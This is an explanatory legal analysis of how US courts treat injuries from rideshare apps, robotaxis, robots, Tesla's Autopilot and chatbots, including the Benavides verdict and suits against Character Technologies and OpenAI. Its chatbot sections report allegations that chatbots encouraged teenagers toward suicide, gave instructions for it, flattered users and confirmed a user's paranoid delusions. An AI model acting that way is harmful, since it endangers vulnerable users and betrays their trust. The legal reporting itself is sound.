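A federal court in Kansas had already reasoned along these lines, writing that Lyft offers a service "but it provides its own proprietary product" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lyft Rider Advances Product Liability Claim Over Alleged Rape*, 2024). In California, McLaughlin (2023) let a claim proceed in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* because the claimants had alleged that the app was a product, and she had to accept that at that stage. But Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the California state cases against Uber, threw out the strict liability claims, according to Advocate Magazine's *Liability in TNC (Uber/Lyft) sexual-assault cases*. Trial courts in Illinois and Florida have also ruled against claimants. All these rulings came before trial, and most came from trial courts, whose decisions other courts need not follow.

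Uber's passengers have so far gained little from their success on the product question. In February 2026 a federal jury in a test case awarded one of them $8.5 million, but JURIST's *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case* reports that the jury found neither a design defect nor negligence, so she won on another theory. Jurors had heard that Uber's algorithm scored the trip's risk at 0.81 out of 1 and that Uber sent the driver without a warning.

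Passengers have done better by treating the ride as a service. A common carrier, such as a railway or a taxi company, owes its passengers more than ordinary care. Schulman, who had thrown out the strict liability claims, held that Uber was a common carrier and owed its passengers the "utmost care and diligence", according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Will Face Trial in California Rider Sexual Assault Cases* (2025). Breyer ruled in 2026 that Uber was a common carrier and could not pass its duty on to its drivers, Top Class Actions (2026) reports. A company that insists it only provides transport can therefore owe a higher duty of care than a company sued for negligence over an ordinary product.

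Chatbot companies might find the label awkward too. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a complaint that the insurer Nippon Life filed against OpenAI in March 2026, after someone used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer. The insurer alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT practised law without a licence, but doesn't plead that it is a defective product. No court had ruled on that theory of unlicensed practice when the firm wrote, but a company that says its system is just like a professional adviser would find it hard to refuse to be held to a professional's standard.

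### Robotaxis and rented robots

Suppliers of embodied AI can still argue that they provide a service rather than a product. A robotaxi passenger buys a ride, and a warehouse can rent robots by the month.

No American court appears to have decided whether an injured robotaxi passenger can treat the ride, or the driving system behind it, as a product. Breyer's airline example suggests that the answer depends on the company. A taxi firm that bought finished robotaxis would be like the airline, and a passenger would have to sue it for negligence. Waymo designs its own driving system and also runs the taxis, so it is more like an airline that builds its planes. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises other claimants' lawyers to name the driving system, or its software and sensors, as the product rather than "the ride". In one such lawsuit in San Francisco, InstaLaw's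 *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages* (2025) pleads strict liability and negligence against Waymo on behalf of Jenifer Hanki, though so far these are only allegations.

One reason for the lack of decisions is that passengers agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Gino Wilkins worked for the robotaxi company Cruise but was riding as an ordinary customer when he was hurt. He sued for negligence and product liability, among other claims. In July 2026 the California Court of Appeal sent the whole case to arbitration, because Cruise's app had told him that by continuing he accepted its terms. LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026) notes that those terms ran to about 31 screens on a phone. Two General Motors companies that had not signed the agreement could also rely on it. The court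 did not have to decide whether Wilkins had used a product or a service.

A company can still be held liable in arbitration. *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that an arbitrator held Uber liable for a driver's negligence and rejected the argument that the company was not responsible for a contractor. But an arbitrator's award sets no precedent, so the law on robotaxi passengers may develop slowly. Pedestrians and cyclists who have no account can go to court, according to Cowan, but it is uncertain whether a guest in someone else's ride can. The first appellate ruling on a robotaxi's driving system may well come in a case brought by someone who was outside the vehicle.

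Rented robots are an easier case, because a robot rented by the month is a leased machine. The CLM article reports that the humanoid robot NEO costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month on subscription. After 40 months a subscriber has paid nearly the full price, and it would be hard to justify giving a subscriber hurt by the robot fewer rights than a buyer. But NEO handles only 60 to 70 per cent of its work by itself, and a person in California wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it for the rest. If NEO drops a pan of hot oil on someone while the remote operator is controlling it, the natural claim is for the operator's negligence, whereas if it was running by itself, the claim is about a product. An injured customer may not know whether the operator or the robot was in control until the company hands over its logs.

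### When the maker of a part answers for the whole

A humanoid's maker may also rely on another company's model, which makes the model's developer a component supplier. Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement, such a supplier can be liable for a part that is defective in itself, such as a brake that fails. It can also be liable for a sound part, but only if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

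This limit protects companies whose parts end up in machines they know little about. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), scalding water overflowed from a tank at a coffee plant and badly burned a worker. The tank's fabricator had followed the buyer's specifications, and others were responsible for installing the safety devices. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that the fabricator was not strictly liable for the missing devices.

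Under the official comments to section 5, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specifically for the buyer's product, helps alter that product to fit the part, or plays a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice about it is not enough by itself.

A developer that offers one general model to any paying customer may not know that a customer has connected it to a robot. Its position is much like the tank company's. A developer that trains a version on recordings from one robot's cameras and tests it in that robot has clearly taken part in the design. Many arrangements will fall between these two, with the developer's engineers helping a customer write instructions for the model or track down errors. A court could then rely on those engineers' emails to decide whether the developer gave advice or helped to design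 a robot.

A sound model is also harder to define than a sound brake. A model that misreads one word in ten thousand might be excellent for summarising meetings but unacceptable for dispensing methotrexate. The developer will argue that the dispenser's maker chose the wrong part, and the man will argue that a developer that advertises its model for medical devices must supply one fit for them.

Even then, section 5 applies to components of products, so the developer can still argue that it supplied a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge let a component-supplier claim against Google over a chatbot proceed, but no reported decision appears to apply the doctrine to a hosted model that steers another company's robot.

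### One robot and four companies

Suppose one company builds robots that carry trays in care homes, and a separate developer hosts the model that steers them. A fleet company buys the finished robots and rents them to a care home by the month. One night the developer updates the model. The next morning, a robot that used to stop when people stepped in front of it only slows down, and it knocks over a visitor, who breaks her hip.

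The visitor can sue the robot's builder, whereas a chatbot's user usually has no hardware builder to sue. The builder faces strict liability for the whole design because it sold the finished robot. In a 1964 case against Ford, the Supreme Court of California held that the maker of a finished car could not escape liability by tracing the defect to another company's part. The builder's best defence is that the robot stopped for people on the day it was sold. The visitor could reply that the robot was unsafe from the start because it lacked a bumper switch to cut the motors regardless of the model's commands.

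The visitor would most naturally complain about the update, but her strict liability claim against the developer is less certain. If the model is a product, an update that made it worse at stopping for people looks like a defect in the part itself. If the developer had tuned the model for this robot, she could also argue substantial participation. If the court calls the model a service, she has to prove negligence, perhaps by showing that nobody tested the update on a robot before its release. She would probably also have to prove negligence if the developer had released no update and left a known fault unfixed. Under the Third Restatement, a seller's duty to warn about dangers after a sale depends on what a reasonable company would do, and sellers have no general duty to recall products.

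The fleet company wrote no code, but it leases machines commercially, so it could face strict liability under cases like *Price*. The care home is in the same position as the airline, because it uses the robot to look after its residents. The visitor would have to show that the home was careless, for example that its staff had seen near misses and said nothing. If the fleet company had operated the robots itself and charged the home for delivering trays, it would have a much stronger argument that it was a service provider. Shook & Stone, a claimants' law firm, makes the same distinction for robotaxis. It says strict liability applies to the vehicle's manufacturer, the developer of the driving system and the maker of a failed part, while a company that only maintained, dispatched or monitored the vehicle usually has to be sued for negligence.

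The visitor signed nothing, so none of these companies can hold her to a contract, but they can use contracts to shift the cost among themselves. The developer's terms might require the builder to reimburse it for damages, as Safeway had promised to do for PDX, but the visitor could still sue the developer. A resident who had accepted the terms of the robot's app might have to go to arbitration, possibly against all the related companies, as Wilkins did. But under section 18 of the Third Restatement, a company that sells a new product cannot use its terms to disclaim strict liability for physical injury.

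## How have courts treated injuries caused by robots and automated vehicles?

The visitor with the broken hip would probably not have to prove that the care-home robot was a product. In lawsuits over factory robots, surgical robots and self-steering cars, the makers have seldom denied selling a product. They have usually argued that the claimant could not show a defect or that somebody else caused the accident, and they have often won.

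Most of the machines in the older cases had little or no AI. A typical factory robot repeats a fixed program, and a surgeon steers a surgical robot's arms from a console. The cases are still useful because they show what the parties dispute when they agree that the machine is a product.

### Factory robots

An injured worker usually cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation, which is insurance that pays regardless of fault, replaces that lawsuit. The worker can still sue the robot's manufacturer, which tends to blame the employer.

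In 1979 Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, to fetch parts, and a one-ton robotic vehicle struck and killed him. His family sued Litton Industries, which had made the storage system, and argued that the system lacked safety devices such as an alarm to warn workers of approaching vehicles. In 1983 a jury awarded them $10 million.

In *Jones v. W+M Automation* (2006), the claimant had gone behind a safety fence at a General Motors plant when a robot's gripping arm hit him in the head. General Motors had installed the robot without an interlock, a device that cuts the power when someone enters the area. New York's Appellate Division ruled for the companies that had supplied the robot's parts, because the parts were not defective when they left the suppliers' control.

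Both men were in a place where a moving machine could reach them. The cases differ in how much of the installation the defendant was responsible for. Litton had made a whole system, so it was responsible for the missing alarm, as Prodomax was for the missing safeguards in *Holbrook*. The defendants in *Jones*, like the tank's fabricator in *Zaza*, had supplied parts for an installation that somebody else left unguarded.

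### Surgical robots

The best-known surgical robot cases involve the da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical. In 2008 a surgeon in Washington State used one to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was the surgeon's first da Vinci operation without an experienced colleague supervising. Intuitive had advised surgeons against starting with patients who were obese or had had lower abdominal surgery, and both were true of Taylor. He suffered severe complications and died about four years later.

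In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Supreme Court of Washington threw out a jury verdict for the maker of a surgical robot after a trial about warnings and training. Intuitive had warned the surgeon. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a drug or medical device normally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who understands the risk better than the patient. But the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. The hospital needed its own warning because it owned the robot and decided which surgeons were qualified to use it.

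The court applied Washington's product liability statute, and courts in other states need not follow its decision. But its reasoning also fits other robots that an organisation buys and its staff operate. For example, a care home decides which corridors a tray-carrying robot may use and who supervises it, so a warning that reaches only the night nurse may not be enough.

In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2010), the Third Circuit ruled that a surgical robot's breakdown was not enough on its own to get the patient's case to a jury. During Roland Mracek's prostate operation in 2005, the da Vinci robot displayed error messages and the surgical team could not get it working, so they finished with other equipment. He later suffered from erectile dysfunction and groin pain. Mracek had no expert witness and argued that the breakdown was itself evidence of a defect. The court upheld judgment for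 the manufacturer, Intuitive, because he had not ruled out other explanations for the breakdown or shown that it caused his injuries. The opinion does not bind later courts.

Many other patients never got a ruling. In early 2014, Intuitive set aside about $67 million to settle claims over the da Vinci.

### The crash in Key Largo

The most important case about automated driving so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving near his home in Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot kept the car in its lane and controlled its speed. Engineers class it as Level 2 driver assistance, which means the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

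Autopilot would go no faster than 45 miles per hour on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign at the T-junction where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

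The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) states that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not apply the emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the impact and showed a visual alert. McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash.

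Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla for a design defect, a manufacturing defect, failure to warn and negligent misrepresentation. A claimant in Florida has to show that a "product" caused the injury, but Tesla fought the case on other grounds, and the headings of its long post-trial motion don't mention the product question (Tesla, 2025). The claims mostly concerned software, but because the software came inside a car, Tesla had little room to dispute that a product was involved.

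### The claims that reached the jury

In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed two of the four claims. The manufacturing claim failed because there was no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's design. The claimants argued that she should leave the matter open because experts had not settled whether mistakes in developing AI count as design or manufacturing defects. She called that argument "specious". The claimants still had to prove that something had gone wrong with this particular car, however complicated the technology.

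The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement. Benavides and Angulo were standing by a road, and nothing suggested that Tesla's statements about Autopilot had reached them.

The design claim concerned where Tesla let drivers use Autopilot. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the automatic steering only on highways and other limited-access roads, yet the car allowed McGee to use it on a two-lane rural road with a stop sign at the end. The claimants' experts said that Tesla should have used geofencing to block it there, and pointed out that Cadillac's rival system already did so. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, had recommended that Tesla add such a limit.

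The experts also criticised how Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" against him for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and carry on with Autopilot.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and it had substantial evidence. The claimants' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But an accident can have more than one cause, and Bloom thought a jury could still find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. He had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

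On the warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. Bloom said the relevant question was whether everyone knew it was dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she left that to the jury. The messages on the car's screen told drivers to pay attention but did not mention the risk of death or injury, so she treated them as instructions rather than warnings. The manual did mention that risk, but McGee had never read it, which in Florida would normally defeat the claim. Bloom let the claim continue because the manual was available only electronically and an expert had testified that its warnings were hard to get to.

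### How the verdict reached $243 million

Jury trials over Tesla crashes are rare because the suits often end in dismissal or settlement, as Fortune (2025) noted when the Miami trial began. Two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot trials in 2023. On 1 August 2025, the Miami jury found that a defect in the car was a cause of the injuries. It assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the claimants, and 33 per cent to Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) gives the jury's figures for total compensatory damages. Tesla owes a third of that total and all of the punitive damages.

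| | Jury's full figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Being bystanders helped the claimants, because nobody could say that Benavides and Angulo had misused the car or ignored its warnings. In most fatal Autopilot crashes, the driver was the one killed, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. If McGee had sued over his own injuries and the jury had divided the fault the same way, he would have collected nothing in most states, where a claimant who is mainly to blame cannot recover.

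### Punishing a company for overstating autonomy

More than four fifths of the award against Tesla is punitive damages. The jury could grant these only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In Florida, gross negligence means a conscious disregard for people's lives or safety.

Bloom allowed the issue to go to trial for two reasons. First, Tesla had not geofenced Autopilot despite the safety board's recommendation, although there was evidence that it could have. The second reason was Tesla's public statements. A Tesla commercial, parts of which were staged, had claimed that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". In 2017 Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, predicted that within about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove. Tesla's own surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought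 the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself.

There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car. Those facts would have badly damaged a misrepresentation claim. They mattered less on other issues, because the statements were relevant to whether an ordinary person would see the danger of relying on Autopilot and whether Tesla had knowingly encouraged a dangerous use. The law firm WSHB advises companies that face such claims to treat marketing material as a potential trial exhibit. Hanson Bridgett reports that the court called some of the Musk quotations used by the claimants' lawyers misleading.

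A machine's maker can therefore face punitive damages for exaggerating how well the machine works on its own, even when the victims never heard the exaggeration. That reasoning does not depend on the machine having a body. A company that advertised a chatbot as a replacement for a pharmacist while knowing that it misread prescriptions could face the same argument, provided that the claimant had a valid underlying claim.

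### The appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858), and several groups filed briefs supporting the company on 9 July.

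The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, disputes the finding of a defect. It argues that geofencing, driver-monitoring cameras, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane were not standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It also argues that braking for such hazards might make a car stop for things that aren't there, and that the car behind could then hit it. The Chamber adds that the claimants said this car needed these features because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them, and that Tesla might therefore have been safer from lawsuits if it had offered no driver assistance at all.

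That last point is weaker than it sounds. A power saw needs a guard that a handsaw doesn't because the motor creates a new danger, and few people would say this punishes the motor's inventor. The claimants argued that Autopilot also created a new danger, by encouraging drivers to stop watching the road. The Chamber has a stronger argument when it says that McGee caused the crash. He was pressing the accelerator, and geofencing would not have stopped him. It would have made him steer for himself, which might have kept his eyes on the road, but that is a guess. The Eleventh Circuit has to decide whether the jury had enough evidence to conclude that it would have.

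The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) addresses only the punitive damages. It notes that the claimants tried the case entirely on strict liability, which requires no fault, while punitive damages require very serious fault. These positions are in some tension, although the jury had separate instructions on misconduct. The foundation relies heavily on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let another claimant seek punitive damages over Autopilot. That court found that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it was decided at the pleading stage, without the evidence she had about Tesla's knowledge of the danger and what other manufacturers could already do. The Chamber replies that federal courts applying Florida law should normally follow Florida's appeals courts, which makes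 *Banner* one of Tesla's better arguments.

Even if the punitive award survives, it may be reduced. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. According to the Chamber, Bloom applied that limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber would apply it to the $42.57 million that Tesla owes, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to about $170 million. It cites a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court of Florida compared a tobacco company's punitive damages with the compensatory award after the reduction for fault. It also gives the example of a company that was 1 per cent responsible for $1 million of harm, which under Bloom's approach would owe $10,000 in compensation and could owe $3 million in punitive damages. Both briefs also argue that the U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages here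 to the amount of the compensatory award, which would leave a total of about $85 million.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the lower limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed. For now, *Benavides* is a jury verdict that the trial judge has upheld, and other courts need not follow it.

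The dispute over evidence may be as instructive as the law. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the claimants did not exist. The best evidence of what Autopilot had detected was digital, and the claimants had to find someone who could extract it.

### Cars with no driver

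McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, bore two thirds of the blame. A vehicle with no human driver has no one in that role to share the blame, as Hanson Bridgett observes about self-driving trucks. Claims against the companies behind these vehicles should therefore be worth more, which may be one reason the companies settle.

In December 2017, Oscar Nilsson was riding his motorcycle in San Francisco when a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt with a backup driver on board began to change lanes and then moved back. He and the car collided, and he fell. In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, he pleaded only negligence, alleging that the car itself had driven carelessly. Because he brought no product liability claim, it did not matter whether the software was a product, and he avoided the cost of proving that its design was defective. General Motors admitted in its answer that the car had to use reasonable care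 in driving, but denied that the car had failed to do so. The two sides settled in 2018, so the court did not rule on whether a car can be negligent.

In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, with a backup driver at the wheel, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber settled with her family within two weeks.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. A court might have had to separate the harm the first driver caused from the harm the software added by moving the car again, but Cruise settled for a sum that news reports put at between $8 million and $12 million.

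All three disputes ended without a ruling on whether the driving system was defective. The suits against Waymo may go further. Jenifer Hanki was cycling in San Francisco in February 2025 when a passenger getting out of a Waymo opened a door into her path. She alleges that the car had improperly stopped next to a bike lane and that a system meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists failed. Waymo can respond that the passenger opened the door. If the case reaches a jury, the parties will argue, as in *Benavides*, about whether a company should have designed for someone else's foreseeable carelessness.

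### When the product question could come back

Tesla made both the car and Autopilot, so no one in *Benavides* had to separate the two. If the claimants had sued a different company that supplied the driving software, the arguments about services and component suppliers would have come up again. A robot's physical form makes it easy to establish that a claim against its seller concerns a product, but this is much harder to establish in claims against the seller's suppliers.

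Even against that company, a claim that is easy to start may still fail. If the man with the methotrexate sued the maker of his pill dispenser, the company would point out that the pharmacy's label said "weekly" and that he took a tablet every morning without checking. Unlike Benavides and Angulo, he was using the machine himself. In most states, he would get nothing if a jury decided he was mostly to blame.

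## How have courts treated injuries traced to chatbots and social media?

Unlike Tesla, the companies behind chatbots and social media usually dispute that their software is a product. They also argue that what appears on the screen is protected speech, and that whoever acted on it caused the harm. Courts first addressed these arguments in social media cases, and the leading chatbot ruling draws on those cases.

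### The same platforms in two courts

Thousands of lawsuits allege that Meta, YouTube and other companies built their platforms to keep children hooked, and that this led to depression, eating disorders and self-harm. A federal court in northern California is handling more than 2,200 active cases, according to McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl is handling another group in state court in Los Angeles. The platforms and most of the accusations are the same, but the two courts gave different answers on whether the platforms are products.

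In 2023 the federal court considered features one at a time instead of deciding whether a whole platform is a product. It asked whether each feature was closer to a tangible object or to "ideas, content, and free expression". A tool that limits a child's time on an app could count as a product because it works like a kitchen timer, while a friend's post could not because it is more like a letter. Under this approach, a single lawsuit can involve some features that are products and others that are not.

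Kuhl dismissed all the product liability claims. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which criticises her ruling, she reasoned that platforms are intangible and that people use them too differently for either the consumer expectations test or the risk-benefit test to apply sensibly. She compared using product liability here to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She allowed the claimants to proceed in negligence, which she thought flexible enough for a new technology.

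SCOCAblog replies that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house with it or hangs a picture. That reasoning works well for a missing parental control, which is missing for everyone, but is less convincing for a recommendation algorithm, whose effect on a user depends on what it has learned about that user. Still, courts hear product liability claims over drugs that harm some patients and help others, so varied effects shouldn't be enough to rule out the doctrine. The federal test has a separate problem, because a teenager who can't stop scrolling has usually encountered notifications, autoplay and recommendations together and may be unable to say which of them caused the harm.

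Other California judges have also disagreed. One held that Facebook was more like a service than a product but did not rule on its recommendation algorithms. Another called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue in a case about children who died after buying fentanyl from other Snapchat users.

In March 2026, a jury in one of the Los Angeles cases found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. No appeals court appears to have reviewed it yet.

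K.G.M. won after losing on whether the software was a product, so losing on that question does not end a case against disembodied software. She had to prove carelessness, but the risk-benefit test would have required much of the same evidence.

### Sewell Setzer and Character A.I.

The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Judge Anne Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so the ruling rests on what Megan Garcia alleged about her son's death.

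In April 2023, at 14, Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character A.I., an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. He talked mostly to characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. Within months he had withdrawn from his family, quit the school basketball team and begun paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found the phone and asked one of the characters what it would say if he came home to it right then. The character encouraged him to, and he took his own life moments later.

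Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products and had rejected claims blaming violent video games for killings. But Florida's highest court considers what strict liability is for and what other courts have done before applying it to something new. Conway followed *Brookes*, the Lyft case about the distracted driver, in which the judge distinguished an app from the ideas it conveys.

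Garcia objected to the characters' sexual conversations and to what they said about suicide. She also objected to the app's design. It did not check users' ages, lacked a reporting mechanism, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like people, down to stuttering and appearing to type. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She wrote that the conversations may have harmed Sewell but were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

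That last step is too broad, since every harmful sentence from a chatbot is possible only because of how somebody designed it. The errors in the mushroom guide were possible only because nobody caught them before publication, and the court in *Winter* still protected the guide. A better test might be whether the company could fix the feature without regard to what the characters say. An age check would pass, but a character's stutter would not, because a novelist can write one too. If the man with the methotrexate complained that his chatbot had no dose limit, his claim would fall somewhere in between, because a dose limit works by reading an answer and blocking it if the number is too high.

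The ruling also relies on weak authority. *Brookes* came from a state trial court, and Conway's other main support was a recommendation in the dating-app case that no district judge had adopted. Her order decided only that Garcia's suit could continue. The court refused in July 2025 to let Character Technologies appeal immediately, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In January 2026 the company agreed to settle several suits, including Garcia's, McGuireWoods reports, and no jury considered whether the app was defective.

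One of Garcia's claims did fail partly because the chatbot had no body. Intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct, which in Florida typically means offensive physical contact, and everything had reached Sewell through his phone or another device. (The claim had a second flaw, which was that the conduct was aimed at him rather than at his mother.)

### Google as a component supplier

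The founders of Character Technologies developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while at Google. Google refused to release it publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left in 2021 to start their own company. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model, and Google rehired the founders.

Garcia sued Google as a component supplier, and Conway applied section 5 of the Third Restatement. Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to what Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and provided the computing power without which the app could not exist. Conway found these allegations enough, at that stage, to support the claim that Google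 had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

Conway was generous to Garcia here, because renting out computing power is more like supplying a factory with electricity than fitting a brake. She cited an earlier case in which a company had not participated substantially even though it designed car seats with the car's maker. If other courts are equally generous, a developer that hosts the model for another company's robot will struggle to get out of a lawsuit early, because it has supplied both the model and the computers that run it.

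Conway also let Garcia proceed with a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and Garcia pointed to research in which Google employees had warned that people might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Many more suits now concern ChatGPT, and as of early December 2026 no court appears to have ruled on whether it is a product.

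The best-known chatbot lawsuit is the Raine family's against OpenAI. According to the complaint, as summarised in the law firm Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, 16-year-old Adam Raine started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April, after the chatbot had encouraged him and given him instructions. His parents plead strict liability, among other claims. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they rely on the consumer expectations test.

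In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with eleven others for joint handling. The San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. The order also halted all challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over, which postponed the question of whether ChatGPT is a product. Despite the proceeding's name, OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to the National Law Review. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

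The claimants who asked for the cases to be combined described ChatGPT as a collection of features: a memory that stores intimate details, human mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and agree with users, prompts that prolong conversations, and constant availability. This is a sensible way to plead after *Garcia* and the federal social media ruling, which both favour claimants who sue over features. But the judge in San Francisco could easily follow Kuhl's ruling, which is not binding but comes from the same state's courts. If so, the families would have to prove negligence, as K.G.M. did.

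In a related case, a federal judge let a suit against OpenAI proceed without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Lawsuits over both deaths allege that ChatGPT confirmed for months Soelberg's delusion that his family and friends were spying on him and trying to kill him. The suit over Adams's death is in the San Francisco group, while *Lyons v. OpenAI*, over Soelberg's death, is in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss *Lyons* or pause it while the state cases went ahead. He refused in April 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

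State governments have avoided the question of whether a chatbot is a product by suing on other grounds. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive and unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) refers to ChatGPT as a "product" in one paragraph and says in another that it provides "an online service". The inconsistency would hurt a strict liability claim, but it does Florida little harm, because a company can deceive buyers of a service as well as buyers of a product.

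In October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026) reports that these suits too rely on consumer protection laws. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and the company's rating of its app as suitable for children of 12 or 13. No court has tested these allegations. Even if the states win, a family that wants compensation for a death will usually still need its own lawsuit.

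### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

Character Technologies' main defence was that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims. It argued that courts had consistently dismissed suits blaming media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a child to suicide. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, published by the Washington think tank AEI, finds a "mountain" of precedent supporting this argument.

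Because a chatbot is not a person and has no rights of its own, the company relied on its users' right to receive the characters' words. Conway allowed this, comparing the company to an Oklahoma beer seller. The Supreme Court had let that seller argue for the rights of young men, who had to be 21 to buy the weak beer that women could buy at 18.

But Conway was not yet prepared to hold that the characters' output was speech. The company had compared it to dialogue in video games without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

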